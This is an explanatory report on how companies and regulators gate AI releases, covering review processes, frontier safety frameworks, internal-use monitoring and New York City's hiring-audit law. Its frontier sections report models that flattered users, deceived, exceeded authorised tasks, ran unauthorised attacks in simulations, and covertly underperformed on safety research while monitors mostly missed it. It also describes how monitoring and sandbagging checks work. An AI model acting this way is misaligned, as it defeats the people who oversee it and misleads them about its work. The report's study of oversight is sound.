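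A second, more intensive review covers what Microsoft calls sensitive uses. A case qualifies if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Software that ranks job applicants would presumably meet the first condition. Teams must report such uses to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI, according to the company's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The programme handled more than 450 cases in the year to June 2026, almost a quarter of the roughly 1,900 it has received since 2019. More than 30 per cent of that year's cases involved AI agents or similar tools, and nearly 30 per cent were custom systems for particular customers.

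These figures show how busy the reviewers were, but not how often they changed a product or prompted a new test. Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reports that the company claims to have declined to build and deploy some applications, so a review can end in refusal. Most reviews probably involve much less testing than the most intensive ones. Microsoft's AI Red Team carried out more than 100 operations in 2025. Even if each had covered a different product, that would be roughly one for every 25 generative AI reviews in a year. But product teams and other central staff also run tests.

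Sorting releases by risk saves effort, but a team that understates its risk gets a lighter review. Factual questions such as "Does the system rank people for jobs?" reduce this problem because they are harder to answer too optimistically than "Is the system high-risk?" Microsoft has also added quality checks on how releases are sorted.

### Early or just before launch

Under the 2022 version of Microsoft's Standard, teams completed an impact assessment early in a project that described what the system was for, whom it could affect and what harm it might do. Reviewers had to approve the assessment before development started, and teams had to update it at least once a year and before each new stage of release. Microsoft also uses the assessment to get teams to think about "unsupported uses", which are foreseeable uses they have not designed or evaluated the system for.

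Stanford University has tried an even earlier review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe in *Ethics and Society Review*. Researchers who apply to a participating grant programme write a statement about their project's risks to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from several disciplines discusses the statement with them and may ask for changes. The researchers can't receive the money until they have completed this process.

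In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals to a large AI grant programme. Of the researchers surveyed afterwards, 58 per cent felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. Only about two dozen people took part in the survey, so the 95 per cent interval for the 58 per cent figure is 37 to 77 per cent. Researchers who liked the process may also have been more likely to respond. The survey measured only whether researchers felt the review had influenced their designs, and a design can change without any additional testing. Still, the review was much better received than most compulsory paperwork, perhaps because the researchers talked with the panel while their plans were still easy to change.

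An early review can't test the model because it hasn't been built yet. The recruiting company could hold a short meeting at the start to choose the fairness test and find the data, then have the same reviewer check the results before launch.

### Advice or veto

Google began reviewing products against its AI Principles after publishing them in 2018. A central team handled most reviews and passed difficult cases to senior executives. Some reviews led Google to turn down work. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had declined to help a financial firm decide whom to lend to, because the technology could perpetuate racial and gender bias.

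Two reviewers recommended blocking the 2023 launch of Google's chatbot Bard, according to people who spoke to Grant and Weise (2023) for *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution*. Those people said the director of the review team removed the recommendation and played down the risks. The director said that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added further risks. On either account, the two reviewers could not stop the release.

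In February 2025 Google removed from its principles a list of applications it would not pursue, including weapons. Its leaders cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. A reviewer can enforce a fixed prohibition more easily than a general instruction to weigh benefits against risks.

A veto can also fail if a team can release a model without asking. Microsoft and OpenAI created a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 with Bing search users in India without the board's approval. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who reported that users did not know they were trying GPT-4 and that OpenAI had advised against the test.

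The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Microsoft first denied a former OpenAI researcher's claim about the unapproved test, then confirmed it. Microsoft has also written that GPT-4 went through the joint review process. Both can be true, because the board could have reviewed the model after the test in India and before its wider release.

Some people in India had noticed problems with a Bing chatbot. It told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", Semafor reported, and a customer service representative on Microsoft's forum did not seem to know what another complaint was about. GPT-4 may not have written these replies, since a company spokesperson said the chatbot, codenamed Sydney, used earlier models, according to Al-Sibai in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago*. When American users met similar hostility in February 2023, Microsoft's technology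 chief, Kevin Scott, said such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Fortune (2023) pointed out that the Indian user had apparently encountered them months earlier.

Scott had a point about laboratories, and a small trial with real users can be a useful safety test. A team that wants to run one should still ask the board to approve it, tell the users about it and have someone read their complaints.

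The Indian test later became one of the concerns that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. The directors had not heard about the test from him. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, adds that Altman told them the joint safety committee had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but one director later learned that it had approved only one. People who oversee a reviewer should be able to read the approvals themselves instead of relying on an executive's summary.

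A team can also bypass a veto by mistake. In April 2024, a Microsoft research group in Beijing published a model and took it down within hours. According to Slashdot, the researchers said they had "accidentally missed" the required safety testing. Company policy required the Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, but evidently nothing stopped the group from publishing without approval.

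A company might still prefer reviewers who only advise, because teams may admit problems sooner to a colleague who can't block their launch. A reviewer who can block launches may also block too many if managers blame them for every harm and never for a delay, as critics say of drug regulators. However, advice is easy to override quietly, as the example of the fair-lending teams suggests.

The recruiting company could let its reviewer stop a release, and let one named executive overrule the reviewer by giving written reasons. The publishing software should require approval from the reviewer or that executive for the exact version being released. It should also treat any use on real applicants as a release, including a trial with a single customer, so that a team can't avoid review by calling its launch an experiment.

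### One person or a committee

A committee can combine legal, technical and social expertise, and a product manager will find it harder to pressure six people than one. But a committee may meet too rarely to review ordinary releases, and each member may assume that another has read the test results. Microsoft's president and chief technology officer lead its Responsible AI Council, which holds quarterly oversight meetings. For day-to-day work, the company relies on division leaders and "champions" within product groups.

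The most relevant experiment used AI agents, not people. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude models build software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, while in others a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

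The teams generally built less safe software than the single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and much smaller for the two least capable ones.

The researchers then tried several ways to close the gap, with about 30 runs of each for every model. Mutual critique did not reliably work, even when agents needed a reviewer's approval to finish their part and the reviewer had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety was also unreliable. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught across the models by about 26 percentage points compared with an ordinary team. Adding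 a written safety specification from the manager raised the gain to 32 points and gave the most consistent results.

In transcripts of the runs, agents in ordinary teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed sick patients, or to fix the problem once they had seen it. This may explain the difference between teams and single agents, since the three behaviours statistically accounted for 84 per cent of it. They accounted for less in a second task, building a news recommender. In that task, a safety lead without the written specification helped only some of the models. Higher safety scores also had a drawback, since catching more sepsis cases generally meant treating more patients.

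Language models have no careers to protect or colleagues to offend, so the result may not hold for people. It does suggest that the recruiting company could try, at little cost, making one person responsible for who reaches the top fifty, with the authority to change any part of the system. Otherwise, if one engineer approves the data, another the scoring model and a third the ranking page, each may do careful work while nobody checks the final list. If AI agents build the software, the result is more direct evidence for giving one of them this role.

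### More releases than reviewers can read

A single reviewer can easily become overloaded, especially now that AI tools help engineers produce more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 code changes a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate is that developers' own use of AI increased output roughly 1.5-fold. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time, so its cause is uncertain.

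The number of changes at the company grew 3.1-fold, partly because more people were submitting them, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to handle.

| Share of code changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

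The volume of changes grew 3.1-fold, so the number that received a written human comment rose by about two-thirds, even though their share fell from 39% to 21%. The number that no human reviewed grew about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality did not collapse. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. An engineer would also have little reason to reverse a change that made a hiring model less fair, because the software would appear to work normally. The study covers only code review at one company, and code review is usually quicker than a pre-release safety or fairness review.

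The recruiting company could run into the same problem. Suppose a careful review takes three days and the company's only reviewer works 200 days a year. Reviewing 40 releases a year takes 120 of those days. If AI tools triple the number of releases to 120, reviewing them all would take 360 days.

A questionnaire could pick out the risky ones. Suppose ten of the 120 releases are risky, and the questionnaire flags eight of them along with 22 harmless ones. The reviewer can handle those 30 in 90 days, but two risky releases are now among the 90 that go out without a review. Spot-checking nine of the 90 at random would take another 27 days and give the following chance of finding at least one of the two:

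1 − (81 × 80) ÷ (90 × 89) ≈ 19%

If the reviewer spent nearly all the remaining time on spot checks, 36 checks would raise the chance to about 64 per cent. The same calculation applies to Meta's audits of automated decisions, so their value depends heavily on how many decisions the auditors examine.

Automated reviewers can do some of the work, such as confirming that a results file matches the model's version number. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and to set targets for the coverage and depth of reviews as well as for output. The recruiting company could also hire a second reviewer or release less often. It could detect overload early by counting the approvals that include a written comment, although a rushed reviewer can still add a comment like "looks good" without reviewing carefully.

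## Release gates at frontier developers

At a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, a reviewer may have to judge whether a model could help someone attack a power grid or build a biological weapon. The largest developers have written rules for these decisions, usually called frontier safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, applies it to its own models and can change it. Outsiders know about these release gates mainly from company documents and journalism about individual launches. That evidence shows how particular decisions went, but not how many extra tests the frameworks have caused.

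### From a capability threshold to a decision

A company describes a dangerous ability in its framework and sets a capability threshold, the level of that ability at which it must act. It then tests new models for the ability. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must add safeguards, and someone decides whether they are good enough for the work to continue.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last rewritten in April 2025, has two capability thresholds. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI commits not to deploy one until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A model with Critical capability could open up entirely new routes to severe harm, so OpenAI also requires safeguards during its development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation,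 but management makes the final decision (The Decoder, *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*).

OpenAI applied this process in the summer of 2026 to an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes tests of whether the model could turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent on the standard benchmark, but its training data might have included those flaws, so OpenAI built a second benchmark from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on the second benchmark than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the tests it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

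According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 text had not yet specified what should follow when a model reached a Critical threshold. The threshold prompted an expensive response, but OpenAI's executives had to work it out as they went along. The company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and moved Astra's work into more secure computing environments, as it explains in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also announced it was rewriting the framework.

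Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar documents, which differ most in what they require once a model has crossed a threshold.

| Part of the gate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025, under revision since August 2026 | *Responsible Scaling Policy*, rewritten in February 2026 | *Frontier Safety Framework*, September 2025 version |
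| Threshold | High and Critical capability | Capability levels, for example in weapons and in speeding up AI research | Critical Capability Levels |
| Test | Capability tests before deployment | Capability tests that feed into regular risk reports | Early-warning tests, meant to raise an alarm before a model reaches a level |
| Safeguard | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" severe risk | Some measures the company promises to take alone, and others it recommends for the whole industry | A safety case, a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable |
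| Who decides | Management, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Internal governance bodies |

All three frameworks amount to sign-offs, because release depends on how employees of the company that wants to launch interpret the words "sufficiently", "adequate" and "acceptable". The frameworks also cover only severe harm. None requires an ordinary fairness test before release, so a chatbot could pass every required test and still give worse answers to older people.

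### Days instead of months

A capability threshold is of little use if testers don't have time to check whether the model has crossed it. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4, which went through about six months of testing before its 2023 launch, said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

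OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair answer for benchmarks that software can run overnight, but a weaker one for red teaming, because people need time to think of new attacks and build on those that nearly worked. The report relied on anonymous accounts, and nobody has counted the problems that testers missed for lack of time. But METR, an independent evaluator, warned the same month that its results for OpenAI's o3 model were preliminary because it had examined the model in a short time and with limited information.

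Reports on the tests have also come late or not at all. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model" and so would not get one (TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025)). Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The company said the first release was experimental and that it had already tested the model.

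A missing system card doesn't prove that testing was skipped, and Google may well have done everything it said, but outsiders had no way to check while people were already using the model. In both cases the company avoided or postponed the report by labeling the model "not frontier" or "experimental". Google's director of product reviews had made much the same argument about the chatbot Bard two years earlier. A gate therefore needs a written definition of the releases it covers, and somebody outside the launch team should apply that definition.

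### The flattering update

OpenAI ran its usual tests on an update to GPT-4o, then released it on 25 April 2025 despite a warning from some of its testers. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with them too readily and encouraged angry or impulsive ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's own account, reports that automated evaluations looked good and that the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy among its launch evaluations, so it had to weigh the testers' vague concern against favourable results from the evaluations and the user trial. It released the new version, and later called this the wrong decision.

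The numbers partly measured the sycophancy itself, because people often enjoy flattery and may favor a sycophantic model when asked which version they prefer. The recruiting company would run the same risk if it judged a new model by recruiters' satisfaction with the top fifty candidates, since recruiters who prefer younger candidates would be pleased with a biased list.

OpenAI then changed its launch process, saying it would formally treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and a bad personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when nobody could measure them precisely and the user trials looked good. This gives testers' concerns some official weight but leaves open how much concern is enough to block a launch. A manager facing a launch date may still give more weight to measured results than to a tester's unease. The recruiting company could let any experienced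 tester postpone a launch by two days, which is long enough to run a small test of a suspected problem.

### A model that failed its alignment tests

In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, because of test results. After the Wall Street Journal reported that the release was off, OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked without checking back. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it accurately reported what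 it had done.

The decision seems to have been costly. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, noted that the news came just before OpenAI's annual developer event and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to dismiss the announcement as a way to make the product sound powerful, but thought this was unlikely to be the whole explanation, partly because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

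The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's executives chose to stop, which its written rules allowed but did not require. The thresholds in the *Preparedness Framework* did not require it because they concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI puts related problems, such as a model that deliberately underperforms or gets around safety mechanisms, in a separate group for further research. The closest rule is OpenAI's promise, after the sycophancy episode, to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch. This gave the safety team recognised grounds to object but set no score that a model had to reach. Jain's "bar" may refer to a more exact internal standard, but the public explanations give no figure for it.

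Comparison with the previous model is still a useful gate. "No more deceptive than the version already on sale" is much easier to apply than "safe enough", and it avoids blocking an improvement. But the old model may not be a good standard. On the day OpenAI confirmed its decision, the UK's AI Security Institute published a report on GPT-6 Astra, which was already available to the public. Jackson reports that, in simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models, including creating fake identities to deceive software developers. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets it had labelled as real.

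In OpenAI's own tests, which had been more favourable, GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions (OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*). Results can differ between tests without anyone misreporting them. But if a gate compares each new model with the previous one, an error in assessing the previous model also affects the assessment of the new one.

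### What Anthropic paused

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay announcing several precautions, and news reports sometimes conflated them. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models to let safety and security measures catch up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

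Neither OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra nor Anthropic's pause in pretraining resulted from a written rule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's actions as voluntary and unilateral, and hopes "to formalize" them over time. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explains that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. It was not responding to an incident or to a credible concern that one had occurred. OpenAI could point to a failed test when it dropped Astra, whereas Anthropic paused because it did not yet meet the higher standard it had set.

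The pause shows that a company can delay a release without a disaster forcing it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement. The company had been listed for less than two weeks. One morning's trading is poor evidence of what investors think of safety, especially as the essay covered much else, but it makes the fear that any delay will frighten shareholders look a little less convincing.

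How much the pretraining delay achieves depends on its purpose. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. The figure comes from a forecasting model with many uncertain assumptions, and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants a much longer pause in AI research. But according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), Anthropic itself says its smaller research projects are continuing and will make up some of the lost time.

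The safeguards work done during the six-week delay could matter more than the delay itself. Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff from building models to alignment, security and monitoring. It also plans to set up restricted computing clusters and clean up its training environments. If a release gate gives a team time but no people, as interview studies often find with responsible-AI staff, the team can spend the delay waiting.

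### Promises that depend on competitors

Meanwhile, the written rules became looser. In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The company still publishes risk reports and safety goals, but it now separates the measures it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It promises to delay development mainly when it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

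Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), arguing that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors continued. In June, the company wrote that the incentive to quietly abandon a shared pause would be "enormous", because whoever kept going could take the lead (Quartz, 2026).

A year earlier, OpenAI had loosened its own promise by reserving the right to change its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, would publicly acknowledge the adjustment and would keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

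Anthropic and OpenAI announced these changes. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that a third-party review in July 2026 found leading AI companies had also backed away from some safety protocols more quietly. Kaplan's argument explains why a company might drop a promise to stop, but it explains less well why a company would do so without telling anyone, since competitors can hardly respond to a change they don't know about.

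There is a serious case for conditional promises. If the most careful developer stops and the others don't, less careful companies will release the same dangerous models, and the careful one will lose its influence over the industry. A company that expects to break a strict rule under pressure may also do better to write one it will keep. But conditional promises can all fail together, and they lapse in the situation where people would most want them to hold. If four companies each reserve the right to relax their safeguards when a competitor does, a single careless release permits the other three to relax theirs, and each can truthfully say that it followed its framework.

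Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness for self-improving AI at OpenAI, said GPT-6 brought a significant decrease in monitorability, meaning how well people can detect what a model is doing from the reasoning it writes out. He wanted developers to agree on shared limits "to avoid races to the bottom", The Stack reports, but OpenAI released the model without such an agreement.

The restraint that OpenAI and Anthropic showed in the autumn of 2026 therefore came more from their executives' decisions than from their frameworks. In November, Anthropic delayed a training run, nine months after dropping the pledge that might have required it to do so. The delay is to Anthropic's credit, but because it was voluntary, a new chief executive, or the same one facing stronger competition, could choose differently without breaking a rule. Amodei and critics such as Jackson conclude that governments should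 have the power to block a dangerous model. California, New York and the European Union already place some duties on frontier developers.

### Models at work before their release

A gate on public release can also come too late, because developers first use new models internally for months to write code, run experiments and help train the next model. The main model behind the Hugging Face break-in had not been released, so no decision about its launch could have prevented the incident.

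The frameworks only partly cover internal use. OpenAI requires full safeguards before it deploys a model with High capability externally. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the 2025 text requires only security controls for internal use of a model that is highly capable at AI research. For cyber capability, the text probably also requires safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal deployments. Because these last two provisions depend on scale, a model can be used a great deal inside the company before either applies.

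OpenAI tightened its internal rules after the break-in. It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, so some training and test runs in which models used tools were not monitored. It now requires monitoring for all such runs with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. If the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff from three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This makes stopping the default when staff are in doubt, whereas teams under deadline pressure before a launch often release despite their doubts. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, which gives the company a continuing reason to reduce it.

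Cancelling a release doesn't take a model out of use. Jackson reports that OpenAI plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra while it works on the faults that stopped the launch. This is a sensible way to repair a product, but the engineers will be working with a model that has shown more deception than its predecessor, under rules that outsiders can't inspect.

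Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview's agentic tools for 24 hours. It is now experimenting with a longer gate on internal use, under which it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei thinks the law should require 60 to 90 days. In Lifland's forecasting model, a 14-day wait after every advance would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, several times as much as the pretraining delay. The wait also gives researchers time to study a model before it helps develop the next one.

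The recruiting company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its own personnel department uses the new model to shortlist candidates while the fairness test is still running, the model already affects real applicants. A gate should therefore specify how the company may use the model before testing is finished, as well as when it may sell it.

### Grading one's own risk

Outsiders also know least about internal use, and they depend on the company to describe it. Anthropic's risk reports are long and detailed, but the company writes them itself. In a review published in November 2026, METR judged that the August report had understated how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research.

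METR had looked at internal data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. This matters for the gate because Anthropic has a threshold for that kind of acceleration. Five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. The company said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

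A report can be understated without being dishonest, because the staff who write it have to estimate something that is changing quickly and has no agreed measure. METR needed privileged access to do better. But a company that wants to keep working has a reason to resolve each doubt in its own favour, and many small judgements of this kind can keep a model below a threshold in the report. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) points to Amodei's admission in September that Anthropic was still choosing "what to include and omit".

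Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its review, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, since a description of how AI speeds up research might well be useful to a competitor. But it means readers can't check that evidence themselves and have to trust METR's judgement, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic's.

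Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as employees. They could see the material behind a risk report and notice what was left out. They would also depend on staff feeling free to talk to them. Staff's freedom to talk was part of the dispute when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

### Tests run by the model itself

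Companies increasingly give safety work to AI agents, and OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A model might do this work badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI conceded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as saying he was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it did not like.

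OpenAI reported evidence for this in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. Researchers then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. It completed about 10 per cent of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16 per cent under the capabilities framing, and it did not mention that it was doing worse. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two framings.

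The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, which included teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, but the researchers did not find the exact cause. They studied research tasks, not the tests that decide a release, so the gap may not appear in those tests.

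Suppose an agent is searching for dangerous behaviour in a new model and its completion rate falls from 16 to 10 per cent, a drop of three-eighths. It would try fewer attacks and find fewer faults, and its report would look like a clean result. The release form would not reveal the problem, because coverage would stay at 100 per cent while fidelity fell. Human testers also get tired or lose interest, but not all at once and for the same reason, as thousands of copies of one model might.

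The matched tasks suggest a partial remedy. Before relying on an agent's clean result, a developer could plant known faults in that job and in a similar one described as ordinary software testing, then compare how many the agent finds in each. It could also repeat some of the tests with a model from another company, or with an older model that shows no gap between the two jobs. A model that recognises the comparison could work equally hard on both jobs and make less effort afterwards, so people would still have to read some raw transcripts. The instructions should also allow the agent to refuse openly, because a refusal leaves a blank on the form and the developer can then find another tester before the launch.

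## What happens when the law requires the tests

Companies can loosen their own release gates, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, but they can't rewrite a law. They may still be able to decide that the law doesn't cover them, which matters a lot under New York City's rules for hiring software. Evidence on those rules comes mainly from searches of employers' websites, analyses of the audits posted there, and a state review of the city agency in charge. None of it compares how often employers tested their software before and after the law took effect. There is even less evidence on the newer laws for frontier developers.

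### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers and employment agencies may not use an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. An employer can still switch on an unaudited tool, so the law relies on penalties to enforce the ban.

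An independent auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The audit doesn't have to cover age, so it could miss the recruiting company's problem with older applicants. The first US settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, involved a system that automatically screened out older applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024).

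Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It allows an employer to keep using software that selects women at half the rate of men if the employer publishes the figure, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city expected publicity to lead employers to demand fairer software, because job seekers could avoid biased employers.

The duty also falls on employers rather than the companies that sell them the software, since a city has little power over firms based elsewhere. The recruiting company would have no obligation, but each of its New York customers would need an audit, and the auditor would need data that only the recruiting company holds. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave open how auditors get access to a tool and what evidence they should collect. The rules also don't specify whether the audit covers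 the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 Cornell University students to search the websites of 391 employers as a determined job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates, and 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

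The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or restaurants. Before drawing the sample, the researchers also added to their list employers they knew from an earlier search for audits. The share of all New York employers with a posted audit is therefore probably lower than the 5 per cent they found.

Nobody can tell how many of the 95 per cent of employers without a posted audit broke the law. An employer may not use such a tool, or may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool falls outside the law. It may have posted the audit where nobody can find it, or sent the notice only to people who applied. It may also never have heard of the law, be waiting for an auditor, or have received a bad result and kept it private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", a term that covers both employers that comply fully and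 those in flagrant breach.

The uncertainty comes from the definition of a covered tool. Software counts only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. The city interprets this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose one of the recruiting company's customers interviews only the fifty applicants with the highest scores, while another gives the score a weight of 30 per cent and a manager's opinion 40 per cent. The first needs an audit and the second doesn't, though the same model has scored the same kinds of applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the tool, and only the employer knows how much weight it really gives the score.

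The compliance rate cannot be calculated without knowing how many of the 391 employers the law covers. The 18 audits would represent 90 per cent compliance if 20 employers used covered tools, but only 9 per cent if 200 did. When the researchers wrote to employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said that the law did not apply to them, and some may have been right. Hilke Schellmann, a journalist who has written a book on hiring algorithms, told Columbia News Service that many employers use human involvement as a loophole (*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, 2024).

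Wright and colleagues would have the law cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. A lawmaker could also require every employer above a certain size to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. An employer could still lie in the statement, but a missing filing would show that it had not complied.

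### What the published audits measured

The law produced some tests, or at least some published ones. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025, *Auditing the Audits*) spent hundreds of hours looking for them. By November 2024, they had found 44 reports covering 116 separate audits by at least 11 auditing firms. They found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant tracking software, although the law would not cover all such software.

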